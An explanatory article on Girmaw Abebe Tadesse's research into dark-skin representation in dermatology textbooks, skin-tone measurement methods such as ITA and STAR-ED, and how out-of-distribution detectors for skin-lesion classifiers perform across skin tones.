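# Girmaw Abebe Tadesse on skin tone and fairness in dermatology and health AI

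## The case about missing patients, and how skin tone is measured

Girmaw Abebe Tadesse is a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, where he leads the team for Africa. He did his doctorate at Queen Mary University of London, on recognising people's activities from wearable cameras, and then worked with hospitals in China and Vietnam on diagnostic software at the University of Oxford. According to his Microsoft staff page, he next joined IBM Research Africa and led projects on trustworthy AI. Most of his work on skin tone dates from his time at IBM. His regular co-authors were the IBM researchers Celia Cintas, Skyler Speakman and Kush Varshney. Roxana Daneshjou and James Zou of Stanford, Veronica Rotemberg of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and Jules Lipoff of the University of Pennsylvania also worked on the dermatology papers. Between 2020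 and 2024, he and different groups of these colleagues counted images of dark skin in textbooks, tested how image models respond to dark skin, and searched health records for groups of patients with unusual outcomes.

His subject has largely changed since then. All six of his 2025 publications in the computer-science bibliography dblp, where he is listed as *Girmaw Abebe*, use satellite or other Earth-observation data, on topics such as land-use maps, rice farming and building heights. The list omits at least one health paper, *Forecasting acute childhood malnutrition in Kenya using machine learning* (Tadesse, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025). The bibliography had no entries for 2026 when it was updated on 11 January. He is also listed as a participant in a 2026 seminar, *Language & Voice AI for Africa*.

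### The argument in four steps

One argument stands behind the dermatology papers, and it is easier to assess with its premises apart:

1. Dark skin is rare in the pictures that teach doctors and train software.
2. Skin disease looks different on dark skin.
3. Doctors and models therefore learn to recognise it less well there.
4. Patients with dark skin therefore get their diagnosis later, and more of them fall seriously ill or die.

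There is good evidence that images of darker skin are rare in medical publications. Tadesse, Kim and colleagues (2020) cite several hand counts in *Automated Evaluation of Representation in Dermatology Educational Materials*, the team's first textbook paper. Louie and Wilkes found no pictures of skin cancer on darker skin in four general medicine textbooks. Massie and co-workers found that only 18% of the images in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 1992 to 2017 showed non-white skin. Lester and co-workers found the same shortage in published photographs of the skin signs of COVID-19.

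Tadesse and colleagues treat it as known that disease looks different on dark skin. Few dermatologists would dispute this, but the works the team cites for it are again counts of images, which can't establish it. They are careful about whether missing pictures lead to poorer recognition, saying that the shortage "may translate to the clinical realm". They report no experiment that tests this directly, such as teaching two groups of doctors from different books.

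For late diagnosis, they cite a 2006 study by Cormier and co-workers on melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb, Kushibar and colleagues, 2023) gives figures from later work. Five years after surgery for melanoma, 73% of black patients were alive, compared with 88% of white patients, although the disease is 23 times as common in white people. Black patients were also more likely to arrive with advanced disease, even after adjustment for demographics and tumour characteristics. The harm is real, but it is unclear how much of it comes from teaching, because poor access to a dermatologist would delay diagnosis even if every textbook were perfect.

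Tadesse (2021) gives his own version of the case in *Representation Analysis in Academic Materials*, a talk of 18 August that year. He starts with a familiar problem in machine learning, in which questionable data go into a model and questionable inferences come out. It can be remedied by curating the data, detecting the fault automatically and retraining the model. He then asks about "Biased domain-experts?", with question marks after both detection and correction. He seems to mean that a dermatologist who learned from skewed books is like a badly trained model, but can't be retrained quickly. If so, asking experts to check the software is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since the experts may share its gaps. Tadesse lists four consequences for patients: lack of access to experts, delayed diagnosis, higher morbidity and higher mortality. Lack of access could just as well be a separate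 cause of the delay.

The talk also reports how well the team's early software did. A program that separates skin images from other textbook images had an AUROC of 0.98 and an F1 score of 0.94, and one that classifies skin tone had 0.89 and 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines precision P (the share of positive calls that are right) with recall R (the share of actual positives that the classifier finds):

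F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 depends on which class counts as positive. Suppose nine in ten images show light skin, and a useless program labels every image light. With light skin as the positive class, its precision is 0.9, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.95, even though it found no dark images. Its AUROC would be 0.5. Tadesse doesn't name the positive class in the slides, so the AUROC of 0.89 is the safer number for skin tone.

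His last slide presents data-centric work as "the way forward", beside the name of Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who argues that better data often matter more than bigger data or cleverer models. Tadesse has kept to this theme. In 2022 he was second author of "Advances, challenges and opportunities in creating data for trustworthy AI" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, with Weixin Liang as first author and Zou as last. In October 2025, when his papers were mostly about satellite images, he gave a keynote in Macau titled "Problem-driven and Data-centric AI for Societal Impact", announced in the United Nations University's *Keynote Speech* (2025).

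### Fitzpatrick type and the typology angle

Counting images of dark skin requires a definition of dark. Dermatologists mostly use the Fitzpatrick skin type (FST), a six-point scale of how skin reacts to the sun. Type I skin always burns and does not tan. Type II burns easily and tans poorly, type III tans after a first burn, and type IV burns little and tans easily. Type V rarely burns, type VI never burns, and both tan darkly. A doctor can assign the type by asking how the patient's skin reacts to an hour outdoors without sunscreen. An annotator working from a textbook photograph cannot ask the patient, so they judge by eye and use the scale to label skin colour.

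Software needs something it can compute, and the usual choice is the individual typology angle (ITA). The program first converts the pixels of healthy skin into CIELAB, a colour space in which L is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b runs from blue (negative) to yellow (positive). Then

ITA = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180/π

where the last factor turns radians into degrees. On a chart with b along the bottom and L up the side, ITA is the slope of a line from the point b = 0, L = 50 to the colour of the skin. Light skin lies high on the chart and has a large angle. Skin with L below 50 has a negative one.

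Tadesse and colleagues average L and b over the healthy pixels, excluding those more than one standard deviation from the mean, and use fixed cut-offs to convert the angle into a Fitzpatrick type. The right-hand column below gives the lightness equivalent to each cut-off for skin with b = 15.

| ITA | Fitzpatrick type | Lightness L, if b = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| above 41° | I | above 63.0 |
| 34.5° to 41° | II | 60.3 to 63.0 |
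| 28° to 34.5° | III | 58.0 to 60.3 |
| 19° to 28° | IV | 55.2 to 58.0 |
| 10° to 19° | V | 52.6 to 55.2 |
| 10° or below | VI | 52.6 or below |

Skin with L = 60 and b = 15 has a ratio of 10/15 and an angle of 33.7°, so it is labelled type III. If the same skin is photographed in weaker light, so that L falls to 55 and b stays at 15, the ratio is 5/15, the angle is 18.4°, and the label is type V. A drop of five points of lightness, on a scale of 100, moves the patient two types and across the line that usually separates "light" from "dark" in this literature. Exposure matters a great deal because all four middle types fit into about ten points of lightness.

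### How far the labels can be trusted

Fitzpatrick type records sensitivity to the sun, so two people who burn alike may differ in colour. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* that the ITA bins are based on more than 35,000 measurements, all from people of European ancestry. The first version stopped at "tan", and the classes for dark and very dark skin came later. Researchers have not agreed on cut-offs, and Kalb and colleagues call any conversion from ITA to Fitzpatrick type highly uncertain.

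Kalb and colleagues also showed that measured skin tone depends heavily on how a program picks its pixels. Cintas is a co-author, so the criticism comes partly from Tadesse's own collaborators. They compared four published ITA methods on ISIC18, a standard collection of 10,015 images from Austria and Australia, taken through a dermatoscope (a lighted magnifier held to the skin). One method, close to the textbook team's, uses a neural network for segmentation, which here means marking the pixels that show healthy skin. Another selects skin by colour thresholds. A third looks at eight small patches near the edge of the image and keeps the lightest, assuming that it doesn't include the lesion. The last corrects the white balance before separating skin from lesion. With the same cut-offs, the four methods gave clearly different distributions of skin tone. The segmentation method assigned type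 II to most of the images that the patch method had assigned type VI.

Some of this was a mathematical error. The formula above works only when b is positive, and b can be negative in a bluish image. With L = 70 and b = −5, the ratio is −4 and the angle is −76°, which classifies very light skin as type VI. The arctan2 function, which accounts for the signs of the numerator and denominator separately, gives 104° and type I. Switching to arctan2 moved about 21.6% of the images from a darker type to type I.

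After the correction, about 99% of the images were classified as skin type III or lighter under both the patch and segmentation methods, and only eight as type IV or darker under both. Kalb and colleagues reviewed those eight with a dermatologist, who judged that they were probably type III or lighter too. They were dark photographs of light skin, misclassified in the same way as the image in the worked example.

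Whether a classifier appears fair can depend on how skin tone is labeled. Kalb and colleagues grouped the same predictions from one lesion classifier using three sets of skin tone labels, and got three different results. With labels from the segmentation method, accuracy fell from type I to type IV. With the original patch labels, it was lowest at both ends of the scale, and with the corrected patch labels, it was lowest for the lightest skin. We can learn little about dark skin from any of these results, because ISIC18 probably contains no one with skin types IV to VI.

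Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025) tested the effect of lighting in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*, using 10,000 computer-generated images for which the melanin content of the skin is known exactly. They rendered the images under 18 lighting conditions and gave the segmentation method perfect masks. With segmentation, melanin explained 50% of the variation in ITA, and melanin and lighting together explained 72%. For the patch method, the figures were 39% and 70%. They recommend segmentation as one of the more robust choices, which is fair as a comparison, but even with perfect masks, lighting accounted for over a fifth of the variation. When converted to Fitzpatrick types, the segmentation results had a balanced accuracy (the average over the six types) of 0.29, compared with about 0.17 for guessing. Many of the errors fell in a neighbouring type.

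Weir and colleagues, including Rotemberg and Jenna Lester, ran a harder test on real patients. Rotemberg and Lester also worked on the team's later textbook software. The researchers recruited 64 people at Memorial Sloan Kettering, with 10 to 12 of each Fitzpatrick type, and examined 1,329 places on their skin. Two raters compared the skin with the Monk scale, which has 10 shades, and the Pantone guide, which has 138. In 47 of the patients, they also took three readings at each healthy site with a colorimeter, a device that touches the skin and measures its colour under its own light.

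The colorimeter's repeated readings had an intraclass correlation of 0.98, where 1 means perfect agreement. Weir and colleagues measured the raters' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for the Monk scale, and 0.45 and 0.37 for the two parts of the Pantone guide. They also tested how well each scale sorts skin by its measured colour, using an index on which lower values mean tighter and better separated groups. The Monk scale scored 2.70, Pantone 7.59 and Fitzpatrick type 10.59. All three scored near zero on a second index, so even the Monk groups overlap heavily. The Monk scale seems the better label for colour, but the margin is modest and the raters came from one cultural setting, which other studies have found to affect such ratings.

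Their result for ITA is the most damaging one here. Weir and colleagues computed the angle from dermatoscope images of healthy skin and compared it with colorimeter readings. The intraclass correlation was between 0.00 and 0.19, depending on the device and the lighting mode, and lesions can't explain the poor agreement because the images had none. However, they took the median over the whole image, including stickers and dark corners, and textbook photographs are taken with a different kind of camera. The result is a strong reason to doubt ITA computed from pixels, but it does not by itself give the error rate for textbooks.

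Using images of the same patients, Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026), in *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, trained a neural network to predict the colorimeter reading instead of averaging pixels. They always tested it on patients who were not in the training data. Its intraclass correlation with the colorimeter was 0.94, against 0.58 for the patch method and 0.44 for a method that groups similar colours. Both older methods did better here than the simple median did for Weir and colleagues, but the handling of pixels differs, and the exact form of the statistic may too. White balancing, which is meant to correct for lighting, made predictions of Fitzpatrick type slightly worse. Those predictions were already weaker than the colorimeter predictions, with a kappa of 0.53 against the types that dermatologists had assigned in person.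 Users of a labelling app, about a third of them medical students, reached 0.66 after a tutorial and practice exercises, with several people judging each image and competing for cash prizes.

The dataset is small, and all the colorimeter readings come from one hospital. The test of ITA covered only healthy skin. No comparable collection exists for checking whether the network works on images from other cameras and clinics.

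Benčević and colleagues nevertheless applied their networks to two public collections that researchers use to build and test skin-cancer software. They estimated that types V and VI together made up 0.9% of the 33,126 images in ISIC 2020 and 0.6% of the 5,240 lesions in MILK10k. These shares are probably too low, because in testing the network placed type VI patients almost a full step too light on average. But the separate ITA estimates, which showed little overall bias, also suggest that dark skin is rare in both collections. Almost none of them fell below −25°, while the colorimeter readings from the New York patients go down to about −50°.

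## Counting skin tones in dermatology textbooks

### The hand counts

Before the software existed, researchers measured the shortage by looking at every picture. In *Representations of race and skin tone in medical textbook imagery*, Louie and Wilkes (2018) coded race and skin tone separately in 4,146 images from four books that top American medical schools assign, three on anatomy and one on examining patients. The racial mix roughly matched the US population, with 62.5% of the pictures showing white people, 20.4% black people and 17.0% other people of colour. However, 74.5% showed light skin, 21% medium and only 4.5% dark. At least three quarters of the pictures of black people must therefore have shown light or medium skin, so a check for racial balance alone would have missed the shortage of dark skin. According to the University of Toronto, the dark share ranged from under 1% in *Atlas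 of Human Anatomy* to 5% in *Gray's Anatomy for Students*.

For *Skin color in dermatology textbooks* (2020), Adelekun, Onyekaba and Lipoff, who all later joined Tadesse's team, counted the skin tones shown in textbook images. Dark skin made up between 4% and 18% of the images, depending on the book, and little had changed in 15 years, as McFarling (2020) reports in *Lack of darker skin in textbooks and journals harms care for patients*. Many of the books had no picture of acne, psoriasis or dermatitis on dark skin, yet relied heavily on dark skin to illustrate syphilis. Labelling the images took over 100 person-hours, which is the practical reason for automating the work.

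### The prototype

Tadesse and colleagues based their first program on the individual typology angle (ITA). A document parser extracted the images from three textbooks, and people removed the charts and diagrams. A neural network called Mask R-CNN then separated diseased from healthy skin, and the program computed the angle from the healthy part. The team compared the resulting share of types V and VI with the hand counts.

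| Textbook | Images | Dark share, hand count | Dark share, prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolognia's *Dermatology* | 2,861 | 11.9% | 17.4% |
| *Fitzpatrick's Color Atlas* | 868 | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology* | 1,528 | 11.8% | 7.8% |

The 10.7% share of images showing dark skin reported in the abstract is the simple average of the program's estimates for the three books. It is close to the 11.1% average from the hand counts only because the program's errors cancel out. The program overestimated the share in one book by almost half and underestimated it in the other two by about a third, so it is of little use to an editor checking a single book. On 93 images that a dermatologist had sorted into all six skin types, the program was off by an average of two thirds of a type.

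Tadesse and colleagues attribute much of the error to segmentation. When the skin was dark, Mask R-CNN tended to mark the whole image as diseased, which left no healthy skin to measure. They think this happened partly because the network's training images, like the textbooks, included too little dark skin.

### How STAR-ED works

In *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED) using machine learning*, Tadesse, Cintas and colleagues (2023) kept the parser for the full version and replaced almost everything else. STAR-ED uses four steps to estimate what share of the skin images in a PDF, slide deck or Word file show types V and VI.

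The parser, called the Corpus Conversion Service, finds each picture and records its page and position. The team discarded images less than 100 pixels wide or high.

A classifier then picks out the images that show skin. It reduces each image to 38 numbers, of which 32 describe the directions of its edges and six give the average and spread of its three CIELAB colour channels. The team trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on DermEducation, a private set of images that dermatologists use to study for board exams. The set has 2,247 skin images and 461 others. On four textbooks, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 and an F1 score of 0.90. Those are good results, but the team doesn't report them separately by skin tone. If the classifier misses dark skin more often than light skin, the count will understate dark skin even if the tone estimates are correct.

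In the third step, the program picks out the skin within each picture. The team replaced Mask R-CNN with a simpler method that keeps pixels whose colour falls within fixed ranges and then tidies the edges. It doesn't try to remove diseased skin, which the team lists as a limitation. To provide a test, a dermatologist marked the healthy skin in 22 images from Wikimedia. Measured against those marks, the program correctly kept 36% of all pixels, correctly removed 34%, wrongly kept 24% and wrongly removed 5%. It therefore kept about 41% (24 out of 58) of the pixels outside the marked skin. Some of these were diseased skin, which the method was never meant to exclude, so the figure overstates its error. The test was also very small, and a single average doesn't show whether the new method works on dark skin, where Mask R-CNN failed.

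The last step assigns the skin tone. The team took ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network already trained on more than a million everyday photographs, and gave it a new final layer with two outputs, types I–IV (light) and types V–VI (dark). They retrained it on Fitzpatrick17k, a public collection that Groh (2021) describes in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology*. Its photographs come from two online atlases. After cleaning, 13,844 light and 2,168 dark images remained, and the team gave the rarer dark images extra weight in training.

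The team dropped ITA because it is sensitive to lighting. When they tested both methods on DermEducation, the network had an F1 score of 0.91 and ITA had 0.36. Labelling every image light would score about 0.80 there, if the team weighted each class by its size as it did elsewhere. To score only 0.36, ITA must have labelled at least two thirds of the light images dark. The prototype's ITA estimates were much better, so the pixels that ITA received probably explain part of its low score.

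Two groups are easier to tell apart than six and match the earlier hand counts, but the "light" group includes the brown skin of type IV. Jean Bolognia, who edits one of the textbooks, told McFarling that she didn't have enough images of Asian skin. A count with two groups could easily miss that shortage.

### Testing the numbers

On Fitzpatrick17k, the network's accuracy was 90%, but always answering "light" would have given 86.5%. Tadesse and colleagues also report a recall of 0.88, apparently the plain average over the two groups. Together with the accuracy, this implies that the network recognised about 85% of the dark images (its sensitivity) and 91% of the light ones (its specificity). These two values also reproduce the published F1 of 0.91, so they are probably close to correct. The network was a larger improvement over a random forest, one of the older methods the team tried, than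 the difference in accuracy suggests. The random forest had an accuracy of 88%, but by the same calculation it recognised only about a quarter of the dark images.

Even so, about four in ten of the images it classifies as dark would actually be light, because there are so many more light images to misclassify. The abstract also gives the tone results (an AUROC of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.91) right after saying that the team tested STAR-ED on four textbooks. But both figures, with the same margins of error, come from cross-validation on Fitzpatrick17k, in which the team trained on part of the collection and tested on the rest.

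An illustration shows what such error rates do to a count. Suppose that 10% of a book's skin images are dark, and that the program has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.91. Then

reported share = 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.90 = 0.166

The program reports 16.6%, because the light images it mistakes for dark (8.1% of the total) far outnumber the dark ones it misses (1.5%). A book with no dark skin at all would come out at 9%. If the error rates are known, the true share can be recovered:

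true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.166 + 0.91 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.91 − 1) = 0.10

The corrected share is sensitive to the assumed error rates. With a specificity of 0.93, the same reported share of 16.6% would mean a true share of 12.3%. An editor would need to label a sample from the book by hand to find the right rates, which would use up some of the time saved.

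Tadesse and colleagues write that STAR-ED's estimates for the textbooks were close to the hand labels, so its error rates there must differ from those in the illustration. With a sensitivity of 0.85, the network would need a specificity of about 0.98 to accurately count the dark images in a book where they make up 10% of the total. It may make fewer mistakes on textbooks, or it may miss enough additional dark images to offset the lighter ones it mislabels as dark. In the second case, the total would be right but many individual labels would be wrong.

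According to the STAR-ED paper's abstract, types V and VI make up 10.5% of all skin images in the four books, and the results section puts every book at 10.5% or less. The hand labels in the paper's table of datasets appear to give a slightly lower total, with 626 images of dark skin among 6,271, or 10.0%. By book, the shares are 6.1% for *Rook's Textbook of Dermatology*, 8.9% for the *Color Atlas*, 9.6% for Bolognia and 11.7% for *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology*, which is over the stated maximum. The 10.5% may be STAR-ED's own estimate, but the paper doesn't explain it.

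Half a percentage point is less than the uncertainty in the hand labels. The earlier hand count of the same edition of Bolognia gave 11.9%, from a somewhat different set of images. For STAR-ED, trained non-dermatologists labelled the images, and their agreement with experts on a subset was between 0.855 and 0.887. If that is simple percentage agreement, it isn't impressive, since labelling every image light would match the experts almost nine times in ten. The evidence supports no figure more precise than "about one in ten", which the hand counts had already shown. STAR-ED's contribution is to produce the count in minutes.

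### Who has used it, and what later audits found

The team released the code and hoped that publishers would run it on books before printing them. In September 2023, the team was still planning to get it to publishers and editors, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Shows Dermatology Educational Materials Often Lack Darker Skin Tones* (2023). Three audits from 2026 did not use the code.

*Representation of different skin colors in German nursing textbooks* (Nagata, Ohde and Kottner, 2026) compared 475 images from ten books with the Monk scale. None matched the three darkest shades, and 92.6% matched the four lightest. Of 48 signs and diseases, 34 appeared only on light skin.

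In *Skin Tone Representation of Early Lyme Disease in Medical Education Resources*, Baffoe-Mensah, Lipoff and Forke (2026) searched materials that leading US medical schools recommend for pictures of one rash, the early sign of Lyme disease. They found 47 pictures, of which three showed dark skin, even though they counted type IV as dark. All three were on websites and none were in the 13 printed books, which included the *Color Atlas* that STAR-ED had analysed. That book has two pictures of the rash.

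The largest of the three audits, *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* (Goyal, Adio and colleagues, 2026), is automated. It cites STAR-ED but uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that was already old by then. The audit started with 40,674 figures from 14 open-access journals and kept 2,025 that showed skin. Of these, 4.8% showed type V or VI skin, and that share did not change significantly from 2015 to 2024.

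Goyal and colleagues are more open about labelling error than the STAR-ED paper is. They compared the model with a dermatologist on 129 figures, using three groups (light, medium and dark). The model and the dermatologist agreed on 67% of the figures, with a kappa of only 0.22. The model rated skin darker on average, and labelled six figures (4.7%) as dark, compared with the dermatologist's four (3.1%). The difference is only two figures, but it is in the same direction as the error in the illustration above, and it suggests that the true share of dark skin is below 4.8%.

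Students also look up skin conditions online, where dark skin is similarly underrepresented. Adler and colleagues checked the first 50 image results for 74 skin conditions on four search engines, and 5.88% showed dark skin, according to Practical Dermatology's *Skin of Color Still Underrepresented Across Major Dermatology Image Searches* (2026). The share on Google had risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but 19 conditions still returned no images of dark skin.

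### What share would be fair

Whether 10% is far too low or nearly right depends on the population used for comparison. Goyal and colleagues use a 2003–2004 national survey in which dermatologists graded photographs of 2,691 American adults and placed 12.6% in types V and VI. Compared with that figure, *Fitzpatrick's Dermatology* is almost representative, and the four STAR-ED books together fall short by about a fifth. Goyal and colleagues also use a deliberately diverse sample in which 44% of people were type V or VI. They get 52% when they weight its racial groups by world population. Compared with either of these figures, the four books have less than a quarter of the expected images of types V and VI. These two figures are rough, because people in the sample reported their own reaction to the sun, and self-reports tend towards the darker types.

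The STAR-ED team leans towards the global comparison. In a blog post accompanying the paper, *Skin Tone Analysis for Representation in Educational Materials (STAR-ED)*, they point out that far more people in the world have dark skin than light, and that students everywhere learn from these materials. They want professional societies and licensing boards to set a minimum share of dark skin, but don't propose a number.

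An editor could instead match the skin tones shown for each disease to those of the people who get it. Baffoe-Mensah and colleagues accept that pictures of skin cancer will mostly show light skin and pictures of keloids (raised scars) mostly dark skin, because that is who gets them. Bolognia and William James, the lead author of another standard textbook, both told McFarling that they include more dark skin for conditions that are more common in black patients. But editors can be wrong about who gets a disease. Bolognia noticed as a student that nearly all the pictures of sexually transmitted diseases showed dark skin, while the syphilis patients she saw were often fair. She wondered whether photographers had chosen people who were less likely to refuse.

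The third option is to show each disease on both light and dark skin, however common it is in either group. Bolognia tries to print such pairs side by side. This seems the best standard for teaching, because the reader has to learn what the disease looks like. The blog post gives two examples. Psoriasis forms salmon-coloured patches on light skin but can be brown or purple on dark skin. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, is pink and pearly on light skin but can be pigmented and shiny on dark skin. However, pairs take up space, and James said that publishers limit the number of photographs.

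A minimum share of dark-skin images for the whole book would not ensure that each disease is shown on dark skin. A textbook could reach 12% with pictures of syphilis and still have none of psoriasis on dark skin. STAR-ED reports only the total, but its parser already links images to their captions, so a later version could count by disease. The team lists text analysis as future work.

### Whether skewed books lead to missed diagnoses

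Doctors recognise disease less well on dark skin, at least in photographs. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri, Daneshjou and colleagues showed 364 images of 46 diseases to 389 dermatologists and 450 primary care physicians in 39 countries. MDedge's *Despite An AI Assist, Imaging Study Shows Disparities* reports that the dermatologists were right 38% of the time and the primary care physicians 19%, and that both groups were 4 percentage points less accurate on dark skin. In the same study, 67% of the primary care physicians and 33% of the dermatologists said they had not had enough training on non-white patients.

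This is consistent with the argument about textbooks but doesn't prove it. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so some of the gap might remain even if every textbook were balanced. Doctors also learn from the patients they see, and dark skin may be as underrepresented among those patients as it is in the pictures.

Results from students are mixed. In *The impact of patient skin colour on diagnostic ability and confidence*, a small pilot, Dodd, Rafi and colleagues (2023) found that students were less accurate on several conditions when the skin wasn't white. In *Evaluation of dermatologic diagnostic ability on skin of colour*, Greene, Ghalambor and colleagues (2024) tested students at a school where only 15% of the teaching images showed skin of colour. The students scored 66% on skin of colour and 62% on white skin, a difference that could be chance. A large effect from skewed pictures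 should have appeared there, though an 18-question survey could miss a gap as small as 4 points. Second-year students did better than first-years on white skin but not on skin of colour, which favours the textbook argument, as one would expect this if the extra year of teaching had mostly been about white skin.

Few researchers have tried changing the teaching itself. Lee, Thandi and colleagues (2026), in *Training Medical Students/Medical Practitioners to Diagnose Dermatologic Conditions in Skin of Color*, searched four databases for studies of teaching meant to improve diagnosis on skin of colour. They found eight, with 667 participants in all.

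## How image models respond to darker skin

The public image collections used to train skin-cancer software contain even less dark skin than the textbooks do. To study one consequence of this, Tadesse and his colleagues tested whether a program meant to flag images too unlike its training data to diagnose works differently on dark skin.

### Why a classifier needs to recognise unfamiliar images

A standard classifier has no output for "none of these". Its last layer, the softmax, turns the network's outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 across the diseases in its training data. A network trained on eight diseases therefore classifies a picture of a ninth as one of the eight, sometimes with high confidence. Researchers call such a picture an out-of-distribution (OOD) image. The term also covers images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

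Clinics constantly produce images unlike those a model was trained on. Cintas (2025), in *Towards fairness in machine learning for dermatology*, points out that clinics' devices and patients often differ from those behind the training data. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the best algorithm in a 2019 international competition had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on a familiar benchmark, but only 58.8% on a more varied set of images. Diseases absent from the training data were particularly hard. A program that detected images unlike its training data could pass them to a doctor.

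### Scanning the network for unusual activity

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology Using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (Kim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector that works on top of an existing classifier. Each unit in a neural network responds to an image with a number, called its activation. The detector uses subset scanning, a fast search for the group of units whose activations differ most from what is expected.

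To find out what to expect, the program runs M training images through the network and records every activation. It then gives each unit a p-value for the new image:

p = (number of training images with an activation at least as high + 1) / (M + 1)

With 999 training images, a unit that responds more strongly to the new image than to any of them gets a p-value of 1/1000. A unit with a typical response gets about 0.5. An unusually weak response gets a p-value near 1, so only unusually strong responses count.

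A single low p-value means little, since a layer with a thousand units will produce several by chance. The detector therefore looks for the set of units that is most unusual as a whole. Kim and colleagues score the sets with non-parametric scan statistics, which assume little about how activations normally vary. The Berk–Jones statistic, a common member of this family, shows how they work. For a set of k units whose largest p-value is α, it reduces to

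F = k × ln(1/α)

so the score rises with more units and with smaller p-values. Suppose a layer has five units with p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.40 and 0.80. The first unit alone scores 4.6, the first two score 7.8 and the first three score 10.5. Adding the fourth cuts the score to 3.7, and all five together score 1.1. The most unusual set is the first three.

A layer with N units has 2^N possible sets, a 302-digit number when N is 1,000, but the program needs to score only N of them. For a set of a given size, the score depends only on the largest p-value, so the best set of size k consists of the k units with the smallest p-values. The program sorts the units by p-value once, then scores the first one, the first two and so on. This shortcut, called the linear-time subset scanning property, finds the exact maximum. Kim and colleagues credit it to a 2012 paper by Daniel Neill. They scanned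 eight layers, added up the scores and treated images with a high total as foreign.

Kim and colleagues also altered each image slightly before scanning it, using a technique from an earlier detector called ODIN. The program calculates how a change in each pixel would affect the network's error, then shifts the pixels by an amount that depends on a setting, ε. A second setting, the temperature, makes the softmax probabilities less extreme. In ODIN, researchers choose the values that best separate familiar from foreign images by their highest softmax probability. Kim and colleagues instead chose values at which this probability separated the images no better than guessing. Their ε of 0.2 is a thousand times the value used for ODIN in their disease tests.

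The change had a large effect on the early layers. When Kim and colleagues scanned only the first of the eight layers, the AUROC for detecting foreign photographs rose from 0.42 to 0.85. They don't really explain why. They also needed foreign images to find these settings, which weakens their claim that the detector requires no prior knowledge of such images.

### Foreign photographs and unknown diseases

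Kim and colleagues took DenseNet-121, a classifier already trained on everyday photographs, and retrained it on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 dermatoscope images with eight diagnoses. To test it on foreign images, they drew ten samples of 260 images each from SD-198, which contains pictures of 198 conditions, mostly taken with ordinary digital cameras and phones. To test it on unknown diseases, they left dermatofibromas (harmless skin nodules) and vascular lesions out of the training data and used them only for testing.

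The table gives the AUROC of their detector and two simpler methods. The softmax score is the network's highest probability, used on the assumption that a low value means the image is unfamiliar.

| Method | Foreign photographs | Dermatofibroma | Vascular lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 0.744 | 0.809 | 0.732 |
| ODIN | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.653 |
| Scan of the last layer, image unaltered | 0.682 | 0.808 | 0.708 |
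| Scan of all eight layers, image altered | 0.910 | 0.476 | 0.404 |

The full detector was clearly the best at spotting foreign photographs, though this was an easy test because a person can usually tell a phone picture from a dermatoscope image at a glance. On unknown diseases, it did worse than guessing because it tended to rate images of unknown diseases as more ordinary than images of known ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the alteration blurs the features that distinguish one disease from another. Scanning the last layer without altering the image roughly matched the softmax score, so this result gives no reason to prefer the more complicated method.

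Unknown diseases are the more dangerous case because staff know when they have bought a new camera, but nobody knows in advance that a patient has a disease missing from the software's training data. Google Research's *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* explains that unknown diseases are also harder to detect, because two skin conditions differ less than two image collections do. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2021), Google's researchers used labelled examples of rare diseases to train a network to recognise outliers. They also broke the results down by skin type and weighted the different errors by their approximate clinical impact.

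### Results by skin tone

Kim and colleagues used the individual typology angle (ITA) to sort the foreign and unknown-disease images into light, intermediate and dark. They tested six versions of the methods on three sets of images. In 13 of the 18 comparisons, the AUROC was highest for dark images, meaning that the methods flagged these most readily. The researchers suggest that the network learned from so few dark images that it treats any dark image as foreign, but they acknowledge that the disease itself may look different on dark skin.

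The count of 13 is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten of the 13 come from the two disease tests, which had only 10 and 9 dark images. With ten images, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUROC by 0.1, and the margin of error for an AUROC of 0.75 is about 0.18 either way by a standard approximation. The six methods' results are also not independent, because they used the same images. On the foreign photographs, where the ten samples contained 326 dark images in total, dark skin scored highest in only three of the six comparisons. The full detector scored slightly higher for dark skin (0.923) than for intermediate (0.920) or light skin (0.893).

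"Dark" also meant an ITA of 28° or below, which includes skin type IV as well as types V and VI. Since dim lighting lowers ITA just as dark skin does, some of the 19 dark images in the disease tests may be underexposed pictures of light skin. The detector would then be correct to treat them as unusual, but because of the lighting rather than anything about the patient.

The biggest gap in the table is the lack of false-rejection rates, which would show patients with dark skin and a common disease how often the detector will wrongly refuse their pictures. A detector could correctly reject 95% of unfamiliar images of dark skin and 90% of those of light skin, and so seem to work better on dark skin. But if it also rejected 30% of familiar images of dark skin and 5% of those of light skin, it would wrongly refuse patients with dark skin six times as often. A refusal may be safer than a poor diagnosis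 when a dermatologist is available, but otherwise it leaves the patient with no diagnosis at all.

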